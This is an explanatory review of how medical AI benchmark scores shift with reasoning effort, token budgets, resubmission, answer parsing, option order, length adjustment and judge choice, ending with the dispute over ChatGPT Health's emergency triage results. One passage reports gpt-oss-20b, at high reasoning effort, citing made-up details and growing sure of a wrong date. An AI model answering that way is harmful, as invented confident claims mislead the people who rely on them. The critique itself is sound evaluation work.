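Other evidence suggests that turning reasoning on produces a large gain. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 74.9% of ordinary medical questions correctly without reasoning and 81.3% at medium effort. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, found that turning reasoning on produced most of the gain and that further effort added smaller improvements, which varied by task. However, Warner and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Mistral's small Ministral models did worse than the ordinary versions on almost every medical benchmark. They could not tell whether the reasoning training had damaged the models' medical knowledge or had been done badly.

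### Raising the effort

The cleanest medical comparison of reasoning effort uses OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run at low, medium or high effort. Warner and colleagues tested both sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, at all three levels. More effort improved results on every benchmark except PubMedQA and a test in which the correct option is "none of the above".

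The gains were consistent but not always large. Going from medium to high effort raised the larger model's mean win rate from 0.577 to 0.587, which moved it up one place in the ranking.

Scores for newer proprietary models change less with reasoning effort. On 148 tasks based on patients' health records in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% at low effort and 72.3% at both medium and high effort. The difference is one task, while typical token use rose by 72% from low to high effort. Each score has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few points. The paper argues that longer reasoning did not help because the hard part of these tasks was finding the right information in the record and telling similar labels apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also barely changed on the ordinary questions in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under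 Misleading Medical Context*, from 83.1% at low effort to 83.5% at high effort.

An unchanged total score can hide changes in individual answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which used four non-medical benchmarks, found that models often failed at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort, even when higher effort raised overall accuracy. On tasks that could be solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

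Medical exams contain many such easy questions. In *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that models can answer up to 58% of the questions in existing medical benchmarks with short, direct outputs. They trained two small models to reason briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones. Across six medical benchmarks, one model's average output fell from 497 tokens to 106 and its accuracy rose by 0.25 points. The other's output fell from 410 tokens to 64 and its accuracy dropped by 1.13 points. Most of the original tokens were evidently unnecessary, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort, because retraining also changed the models themselves.

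Warner and colleagues found that models usually wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, since hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. The gpt-oss models showed the same pattern even though their overall scores rose with effort. *Intern-Med* (2026) reports an extreme case, a general model whose accuracy on medical questions was 45% when its reasoning was somewhat longer than its average and 18% when it was more than two and a half times the average. After medical training, the same model still got 59% right in the longest group, so some models may also use long reasoning badly.

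### Ten million tokens on HealthBench Hard

The UK AI Security Institute tested the other two settings, the token budget and the number of attempts, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on 100 conversations from HealthBench Hard. They treated 16,000 tokens as the usual budget for this benchmark and allowed up to 10 million.

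In each run, the model submitted a reply, and the program then prompted it to refine that reply or try a different approach, up to a limit of 999 submissions. In one condition the program confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other it showed the model how many points the reply had earned. Each model made five runs per conversation in each condition, or 6,000 runs in total, and the researchers scored each run by its best submission.

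Raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points out of 100. The gain was 0.1 points without feedback and 0.5 with feedback. All six models' scores had leveled off before 16,000 tokens.

However, the models hardly used the larger budget because they ran out of new replies. To avoid endless loops, the program ended a run when a judge model found that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Every run without feedback ended this way, as did 99.5% of those with feedback. The result therefore does not show what a model could do with ten million tokens of productive work.

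Repeated submission seems to have had a much larger effect. From the first submission to the best one, the success rate rose by 14.2 points overall (12.7 without feedback and 15.7 with it). These points are not on the same scale as the 0.3, because McFadyen and colleagues converted HealthBench scores into successes and failures to compare them with benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. They counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median of the best scores from all runs. Since half of any set of scores lies above its median, about half the runs had to succeed by their best submission. The experiment therefore measured how many had already succeeded at the first submission, which was about 35%.

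The 14.2 points are thus the share of runs that first reached the passing score on a later try. An improvement from 0.37 to 0.39 counted as a full success, but one from 0.40 to 0.80 didn't count because the reply had already passed. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's HealthBench score would rise by 14 points.

The two findings are also compatible because models achieved 90% of the gain from resubmission within three submissions, and HealthBench replies are short enough that several fit into the ordinary budget of 16,000 tokens. Most of that gain was therefore available without a larger budget, as long as the evaluator allowed resubmission.

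### Who picks the best answer?

Crediting the best submission requires a way to identify it. Here the judge model had the physicians' scoring criteria, which a patient who receives three different replies from a chatbot does not have.

To measure performance without this help, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback. Success rates fell on most of their benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a product could perhaps achieve part of the gain.

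*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a non-medical test of organizing scattered information, measured the difference by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra do each task three times. A majority vote raised its score by 0.5 points, while using the reference answer to pick the best run raised it by 4.5, so the runs included better answers that voting did not select. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a failure did at least as well as always using the highest. This also requires a reliable way to detect failure, which is easy for computer code but hard for medical advice.

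Picking the best answer has a statistical problem as well, because it favors replies that the judge overrated. The Institute used the small model GPT-4o-mini as its judge and checked it against two stronger models. Where the stronger two roughly agreed, GPT-4o-mini's scores were right on average, but individual scores missed by a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions. They do cancel in an average, but not in a maximum. Suppose a model submits three equally good replies and the judge's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest of the three scores will then exceed the true quality by about

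0.85 × 0.24 ≈ 0.20

on average, where 0.85 is the expected maximum of three draws from a standard bell curve. That is large next to a passing line of 0.38. The real inflation is probably smaller, since the judge tends to make similar errors on replies to the same conversation. It still gives a reason to treat the 14.2 points as an upper estimate.

Separate runs raise the same issue. The Institute also calculated how often at least one of ten independent runs succeeded, a measure called pass@10. If each run had the same independent chance p of success, then

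pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On HealthBench Hard, a single run succeeded 50.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the measured figure was 78.4%. In about a fifth of the combinations of model and conversation, none of the ten runs succeeded. The models' failures are therefore partly due to chance and partly due to persistent gaps that more runs do not fix.

### How the results fit together

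The Institute's flat curve is consistent with the gains from reasoning mode and effort in other studies. All six of its models ran at high effort throughout, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, so the score at the smaller budget already included any gain from turning reasoning on or raising the effort. Warner and colleagues saw improvement when they varied effort within a single reply, whereas the Institute varied how long the model could keep revising and saw almost no improvement.

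NAVER's results also make it unlikely that the curve flattened because the models had reached the highest achievable score on HealthBench Hard. Training raised Gemma's score by 19 points without reasoning and by 28 with it, though NAVER used a different judge and the full set of conversations. The version without reasoning improved most on criteria for context awareness, from 9 to 36. NAVER had trained it on conversations with missing details and on replies that asked about them. A model that doesn't already ask about missing details may not start doing so by rereading its own reply. McFadyen and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including limits to the models' knowledge, a judge that misses improvements, and a scaffold poorly suited to the task.

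A larger budget helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The Institute used 100 questions with short, exact answers and excluded multiple-choice questions because a model could guess its way through the options. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average, with large differences between models. The gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not.

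Part of that gain comes from extra guesses. Models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions on this exam, compared with three on HealthBench, and a run counted as correct if any of its answers was right. Even the 8.3 points therefore depend on a grader who recognizes the right answer among the wrong ones. Still, when a question has a definite answer, a model that is told its answer is wrong can rule that answer out. A HealthBench score of 12 out of 20 gives much less information about what to change.

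### Reasoning cannot supply missing facts

Liévin and colleagues had traced many of InstructGPT's errors to gaps in its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested whether modern reasoning models can overcome such gaps by thinking longer. They gave 14 models questions from three general tests of factual knowledge, without internet access or other tools. To vary how long the models thought, they changed the effort setting or the number of thinking tokens, depending on which the model offered. For models with neither setting, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning.

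For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with reasoning effort. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its scores barely changed. On a test that requires combining several facts, GPT-5 scored a few points higher at medium effort than at low, but did not improve further at high effort. These results cover only increases in reasoning effort, and turning reasoning on could still help.

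Longer reasoning also led some models to give more wrong answers. The researchers told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. On one test, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. For example, it first declined to say when a researcher had received an honor. At high effort, it cited made-up details and went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

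There is a theoretical limit behind this. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model and Y the answer it finally gives. With no outside information, Y depends only on the question, the model and chance, so

I(A; Y | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its answer cannot carry more information about the fact than the model already holds. The argument is meant for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other knowledge. Medicine has plenty of these, including drug names and dose limits, but a model can also work out many answers from physiology or from the details of a case. The limit also doesn't prevent reasoning from helping a model retrieve something that it knows but would miss in a quick reply.

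More reasoning does not necessarily protect a model against false information in the question. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* added authoritative-sounding false statements to medical questions. These misled GPT-5.4 less often with medium reasoning (36.1%) than with none (39.6%), but misled Gemini 3.1 Pro more often at high effort (65.0%) than at low (61.7%). For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 71.0% to 77.6%, but also increased how often it was misled, from 37.5% to 54.0%.

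A standard medical exam score would show only the first of those two changes. It also wouldn't show the extra wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found, because a multiple-choice benchmark usually gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

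## How answer format and grading change the score

A correct answer earns zero if the grader fails to recognize it. How often that happens depends on how the evaluator reads the model's output.

### Three ways to read an answer

One method uses a short program to extract the answer letter from a written reply. The program can miss right answers given in words, and it can also extract the wrong letter. In the question about the man with chest pain, where C is correct, a reply might begin "A is unlikely" and end by choosing C. A program that takes the first letter it finds will record A.

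Cloze scoring skips the written reply. The evaluator looks at the model's probabilities for the next token and compares only the tokens that stand for the options:

answer = the letter k among A, B, C and D with the highest P(k | question)

Cloze scoring records the answer letter the model considers most probable, even if another word is more probable. If the model gives "The" a probability of 60%, "C" 20%, "A" 10%, and everything else less, cloze scoring records C, although a user would have seen a reply beginning with "The". Bad formatting therefore can't lower the score. But the model can't reason before answering, so the method can't measure what reasoning adds, and it assigns a letter even if the model would have refused or asked for more information. The evaluator also needs the model's probabilities, which Su and colleagues could not access for GPT-4o.

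In the third method, a judge model compares a free-text reply with a reference answer or a list of criteria. The judge can match a named treatment to its option letter and can grade questions that have no options, but it also makes mistakes. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This helps when the reference answer is wrong, but it makes the grade depend partly on the judge's own medical judgment.

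The required format may also change what the model answers, an issue in the dispute over forced letters in ChatGPT Health's emergency triage.

### Does reasoning make MedGemma worse?

In March 2026 Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the first two methods on MedGemma, Google's medical model. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version on all 4,183 MedMCQA validation questions, first with several prompts and then with cloze scoring. Option A was correct for 32.2% of the questions.

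| Method | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Three solved examples with reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Question and options, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Cloze scoring | 51.8% | – |

Asking MedGemma for reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that medical training had already taught the model ways of reaching an answer, and that explicit reasoning replaced them with less reliable ones. In their account, the model often identifies the right concept early but abandons it as the reasoning continues.

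The reply limit and grading rules may also explain the result. The program stopped every reply after 256 tokens, took the first valid letter as the answer, and counted a reply with no valid letter as wrong. A direct answer needs only a token or two, but a discussion of four options can easily run past 256.

The paper's main example of reasoning gone wrong seems to be a case of this. A baby has white patches in the mouth that leave a red mark when rubbed, and the right answer is D, a yeast infection. Asked to reason, MedGemma began with option A, tuberculosis, and called it rare in children. The limit cut it off while it was discussing option B. The recorded answer was A, although MedGemma had not chosen A and had so far argued against it.

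Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the program failed to find a letter in 1.4% of direct replies and 2.1% of reasoned ones, and argue that this 0.7-point difference in parsing errors can't explain a loss of 5.7 points. But neither figure would include the reply about the baby, because the program did find a letter in it. The paper doesn't report the relevant number, which is how many replies reached the 256-token limit before giving an answer.

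Other details also suggest that truncation contributed to the loss. A program that reads the first letter of an option-by-option discussion will tend to record A, and reasoning raised the share of A answers by 6.4 points, or about 268 questions, slightly more than the net loss. In all three failures that the paper prints with their options, the recorded answer was A. The paper also reports self-contradiction in about a quarter of the failures, as one would expect if the parser recorded a letter that wasn't the model's conclusion. Truncation may not explain the whole loss, because some of the printed chains contain bad reasoning, such as an argument that the trigeminal nerve might be the longest cranial nerve if one adds up all its branches. But the study doesn't rule truncation out, and until someone reruns it with a higher limit, the 5.7-point loss is weak evidence that reasoning harms medical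 models.

Reasoning also helped in one of the study's own comparisons. With solved examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%.

A higher limit reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Warner and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens, 125 times as many, and a newer MedGemma of the same size still hit the limit in 2% of evaluations. Mirothinker 1.5 30B, a general model, hit it in 13%. A low score for such a model may partly reflect replies that were cut off.

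Truncation is less likely to explain the loss from solved examples, since those replies could be a single letter. MedGemma answered A three times out of four, and its score of 35.7% is only 3.5 points above what it would have scored by always answering A. It may have been copying a pattern in the examples. Sadanandan and Behzadan list a condition with balanced answer letters, which could test this, but they report no score for it.

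### What the cloze scores show

On the same questions, the same MedGemma model scored 4.2 points higher with cloze scoring than with the direct prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model encodes more knowledge than its written answers show.

The gap is odd, though, because on identical prompts, a reply at temperature 0 that opens with a letter must open with the one cloze scoring would pick. The two methods can then disagree only when the reply opens with something else. Failed parsing can account for at most 1.4 points of the gap. The rest must come from replies in which the program found a letter later in the reply, or from a difference in how the two runs presented the question. In the first case, the program was probably misreading some direct answers too.

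The paper reports that cloze scoring "recovers 26.3 points" for the larger, 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, but that figure is the difference between its scores on two exams with different numbers of options, 64.5% on MedMCQA and 38.2% on PubMedQA. The gain from cloze scoring on MedMCQA is unknown because the study has no direct-prompt score for the larger model on that exam. The data do support comparing the two model sizes under cloze scoring, where the larger model scored 64.5% and the smaller 51.8%, although the larger model answered only 1,000 of the questions.

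The PubMedQA score is suspiciously low. Even with the full abstract, the model scored only about 5 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Liévin and colleagues got 73.2% on this benchmark from InstructGPT in 2022 with a direct prompt. A medical model released three years later is unlikely to be that much worse at interpreting abstracts, so a fault in the prompt, the output or the parsing seems more likely.

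Google's own tests of MedGemma resemble the study in most of the settings that evaluators normally report. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a single run per question at temperature 0 and lists the same number of MedMCQA questions, 4,183. Google used 500 PubMedQA questions, however, while the study used 1,000. The prompts are probably the more important difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan wrote fixed templates, while Google's team tried prompts by hand until they found ones that worked well. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that the team did this on the training and validation splits for both the new model and the earlier ones.

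Google's figures therefore reflect a best effort to get good results from MedGemma, while the study's figures show how it performs with generic prompts. Google's may also be slightly too high if the team tuned its prompts on the whole MedMCQA validation set, because it would then have scored the model on the same 4,183 questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the smaller MedGemma on PubMedQA abstracts cut in half. Going by the definitions in their methods section, the model scored 44.5% with only the final half, close to its 45.8% with the full abstract, but 13.8% with only the first half. Their other results fit this reading, since the model scored 41.9% with the concluding sentences alone and 28.9% with the introductory ones. Their advice to developers to shorten texts from the end, on the grounds that the model needs the opening, therefore looks backwards. A model that has seen a study's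 background but not its findings may sensibly answer "maybe", which often doesn't match the answer key.

### A more tolerant grader

Warner and colleagues' grader for *Medmarks* accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. It removes leftover reasoning from the reply, ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and looks for phrases that introduce an answer. It also tries to account for negation, so that "not B" doesn't count as choosing B.

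The choice of grader matters most in comparisons between medical and general models, because medically tuned models often failed to follow formatting instructions. A strict grader would count those failures as missing knowledge. With the tolerant grader, medical tuning appears to help. The smaller MedGemma had a mean win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for the general model Google built it from, and the larger MedGemma had 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its general counterpart. Some of that gain might have disappeared with the strict grader.

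A more tolerant answer-extraction program may extract text that wasn't meant as the model's answer, which is why the negation rule exists.

### The order of the options

A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question should pick it wherever it appears in the list. Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in four ways and report that MedGemma changed its answer in 59.1% of cases on average. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% after a random shuffle, and to 20.2% when every option moved one place.

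The last figure is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model could score that low if it had memorized the letters of the original key, but another experiment in the same paper makes this unlikely. MedGemma answered 1,000 of the questions in four different orders, and its accuracy averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points between orders. That result is inconsistent with an accuracy of 20% in some orders.

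A simple grading error would produce numbers much like the low ones. Suppose the model is right 45% of the time in any order, and the program moves the options but keeps the old key. After a one-place move, the correct option never sits at its old letter, so every right answer counts as wrong. A wrong answer lands on the old letter about one time in three:

0.55 / 3 ≈ 18%

The paper reports 20.2% and 21.9% for its two moves of this kind. In a random shuffle, the correct option stays put a quarter of the time, which gives

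0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 18% ≈ 25%

compared with the reported 27.3%. Swapping only the wrong options leaves the key valid, so accuracy should not fall, and in the paper's results table it doesn't. (The text gives a drop of 8.9 points for the same test.) This is an inference from the totals, and the paper's one worked example of a shuffled question does use an updated key. Still, the drops of 20 points and more should not be relied on until someone checks the code, which is public. If the program compared letters without tracking which option each one stood for, the 59.1% is unreliable too.

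MedGemma seems to be sensitive to the order of the answer options. In the four-order experiment, average agreement between orders was 70%. A majority vote across the orders scored 49.0%, nearly 4 points above the average for a single order but only 1.4 points above the direct prompt's score in the original order, a difference within the margin of error. Medprompt's option shuffling also relies on voting across orders.

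Warner and colleagues give better evidence on which models have this problem. They ran almost all their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with shuffled options, and measured the spread between each model's best and worst score. Smaller models generally varied more, but xAI's Grok 4, one of the strongest models in the study, also had a notably large spread. On M-ARC, a small set of medical reasoning questions, they also repeated the test without shuffling to see how much scores varied when the order stayed the same.

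| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

Most of Grok 4's variation therefore came from the order of the options. For GPT-5.1, chance could explain more than half of it.

Grok 4 also lost more accuracy than its peers between the four-option version of the MedBullets benchmark and a version with one extra wrong option. Some loss is normal because a guess is less likely to be right with five options. A model that can answer half the questions correctly and guesses the rest would fall from 62.5% to 60%. Smaller models often lost much more.

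### Longer replies earn more points

Free-text grading avoids option letters, but it makes the score depend on reply length, since longer replies tend to meet more of HealthBench's criteria. A developer could raise a model's score just by training it to write more, even if patients and doctors found the extra text a nuisance.

For this reason OpenAI began to adjust its scores for length in April 2026, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). To estimate how much length was worth, the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line. The adjustment is

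adjusted score = raw score − b × (L − 2,000) / 500

where L is the average length of a reply in characters and b is the penalty per 500 characters. For HealthBench b is 2.99 points, and for HealthBench Hard it is 3.92. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters, so it lost 13.3 points and fell from 64.2 to 50.9.

The table shows HealthBench scores out of 100. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

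| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. By raw score, OpenAI's models have become worse at health conversations since GPT-5.1, and Astra is behind GPT-5.5. After the adjustment, Astra leads, but by so little that HealthBench shows almost no progress since GPT-5. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching the point where the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations written by physicians, on which the adjusted score rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7 for Astra.

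The length penalty is just 0.20 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria covering 34 critical behaviors on which physicians strongly agreed. Longer replies apparently earn most of their extra points on the criteria that HealthBench Consensus excludes.

The adjustment is reasonable but crude, because it penalizes useful additional text as much as padding. It also fails at the extremes, since a blank reply would receive a bonus of 12 points. Ordinary short replies receive a smaller bonus, but it still matters. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the prompts, so the models can't shorten their replies in response to it during the test.

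Mistakes in running a test can change the score about as much. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration. The original HealthBench Professional score was 63.4, according to a launch review by the software company Vellum, so the correction added 1.3 points and widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

### A different judge, a different score

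OpenAI originally used GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Other evaluators often use a cheaper or newer judge. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini, and its scores differ from OpenAI's in a fairly consistent way.

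| Model | Benchmark | Original score | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HealthBench | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | HealthBench | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HealthBench Hard | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| o1 | HealthBench Hard | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench Hard | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Low scores rose and high scores fell. An error-prone judge has this effect. If a reply really meets a share s of the criteria, and the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share b of the met ones, the measured score is

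s′ = (1 − b)s + a(1 − s)

With a = 0.12 and b = 0.24, chosen to fit, original scores of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.60 become about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.50. The formula treats all criteria as equal and ignores penalties, and it fails for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HealthBench Hard, where it predicts 0.13 but the new score was 0.21. Inspect Evals also used a later version of Gemini and, for every model except the first two, only 250 conversations. But the standard errors are about 0.02, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain Claude's rise from 0.02 to 0.21.

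A judge like this also makes models look more alike. With these error rates, a real difference of 10 points is measured as 6.4. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-4o-mini's scores were right on average, which is consistent with this pattern because scores near the middle hardly change.

Two judge models can agree with physicians equally often and still produce very different scores. Suppose physicians mark 50 of 100 criteria as met. A lenient judge that wrongly accepts 20 more counts 70 as met, and a strict judge that wrongly rejects 20 counts 30, yet each agrees with the physicians on 80 criteria. Inspect Evals tried three small judge models, found no significant difference in how well they agreed with physicians, and kept GPT-4o-mini, but the scores from the three could still differ.

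Warner and colleagues used two judges from different companies on most of their free-text benchmarks, so that no single judge's biases would decide the result. HealthBench was an exception, and there they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive.

Response length and the judge used for grading both complicate comparisons between the leading developers' models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a raw HealthBench score of 67.1, about 10 points above Astra's. After OpenAI's length adjustment, Opus 5 scores 57.8 and Astra 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 leads 73.4 to 68.2 before the adjustment and trails 59.8 to 64.7 after it. OpenAI's formula implies that Opus 5's replies averaged about 3,600 characters on the first benchmark and 6,600 on the second, roughly twice the length of Astra's.

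Both rankings are uncertain. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and a judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. OpenAI measured how length affects scores using its own models, so the length penalty may be too large or too small for Claude's replies. A fair comparison would require grading both models' replies with the same judge and estimating the effect of length separately for each model.

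## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on January 7, 2026. By January 11, a team at Mount Sinai in New York had asked it 960 times how urgently a patient needed care, a decision clinicians call triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

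Nature Medicine published the study in February, and other researchers soon repeated the figure. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark from August, cites the figure as evidence that a current consumer tool is poorly calibrated. Another team has since tested six other models on the same emergency cases and measured rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how it worded the case and what answer format it requested.

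### Four vignettes behind one number

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend gave an opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as limited insurance.

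Three physicians on the team assigned each vignette a level of urgency: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring levels. The 51.6% comes from the other half, where they accepted only one.

All 960 prompts followed the same template, whether or not they included the extra findings. The team told the tool to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

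The tool did best in the middle of the scale, with 93.0% accuracy on B cases and 76.9% on C cases. It got 48.4% of D cases right and 35.2% of A cases. When it got an A case wrong, it usually recommended a routine doctor's visit and never sent the patient to an emergency department.

Only four of the vignettes with a single right answer were emergencies. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health answered 16 variants of each vignette, and 33 of its 64 responses were C instead of D. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows where those 33 occurred.

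| Emergency vignette | Responses below D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33. The tool's explanations often mentioned a warning sign and then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The 64 responses come from only four vignettes, so they contain much less information than 64 separate emergencies would. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the 51.6% would be about 6 percentage points. Treating the four vignettes as the sample raises it to about 22 points. A reviewer similarly argued in the study's *Peer Review File* that 960 responses are not 960 real tests if the variants barely affect the output.

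The same reviewer worried that the study had only four emergency vignettes. In response, the team tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and the tool sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported them separately, arguing that the tool recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing. That interpretation is reasonable, though two conditions are a narrow basis for it. Neither rate estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

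### The reviewers' objections

Two of the three reviewers doubted that the prompts resembled what patients would write. One of them also objected to requiring the tool to answer with a letter, since it might hedge or answer differently in its own words. That reviewer suggested collecting open-ended replies and sorting them into the four triage levels afterward.

The team replied that standardized cases let it separate the effects of race, sex, reassurance and obstacles to care from differences in writing style. It added that limiting answers to a fixed set of letters made the results reproducible, because no one had to interpret prose. The team had used one template with "zero optimization iterations" and had not tested other wordings.

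The reply about isolating causes holds for comparisons between the 16 variants. They all used the same format, so the format cannot explain why a friend's reassurance shifted some recommendations. But the 51.6% rate was measured under that format alone, and standardization can't show whether another format would have produced a different rate.

The team also argued that its error rates were probably a lower bound, because its cases were complete and well organized, while real users leave things out and misapply advice. The study cites a trial that UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarizes as showing a dramatic drop in a model's accuracy when real people supplied the information.

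This argument addresses only the model's input. Requiring the model to answer with a letter and forbidding it from asking questions restrict its output, which could make the tool look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues partly acknowledged the uncertainty, telling one reviewer that the direction and size of any difference needed direct testing on natural messages. They were more confident in the published paper, which calls better performance with incomplete inputs "unlikely" but also lists the required letter answer as a limitation.

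An OpenAI spokesperson raised a different objection, telling Medical Economics that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Ramaswamy told DHInsights that the tool had done well on textbook emergencies but struggled where the danger was less obvious. Girish Nadkarni, another member of the team, similarly said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that it had trouble with cases that had an "element of time".

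### The March replication

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to measure how much the format mattered. The first, from March 2026, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new scenarios that language models had generated under a physician's direction.

In one condition, the models had to choose a letter under restrictions like those in the original study. In the other, they received the same patient messages without the restrictions and replied in their own words. Two judge models then converted each of these replies into a level of urgency. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

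The most striking result came from one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

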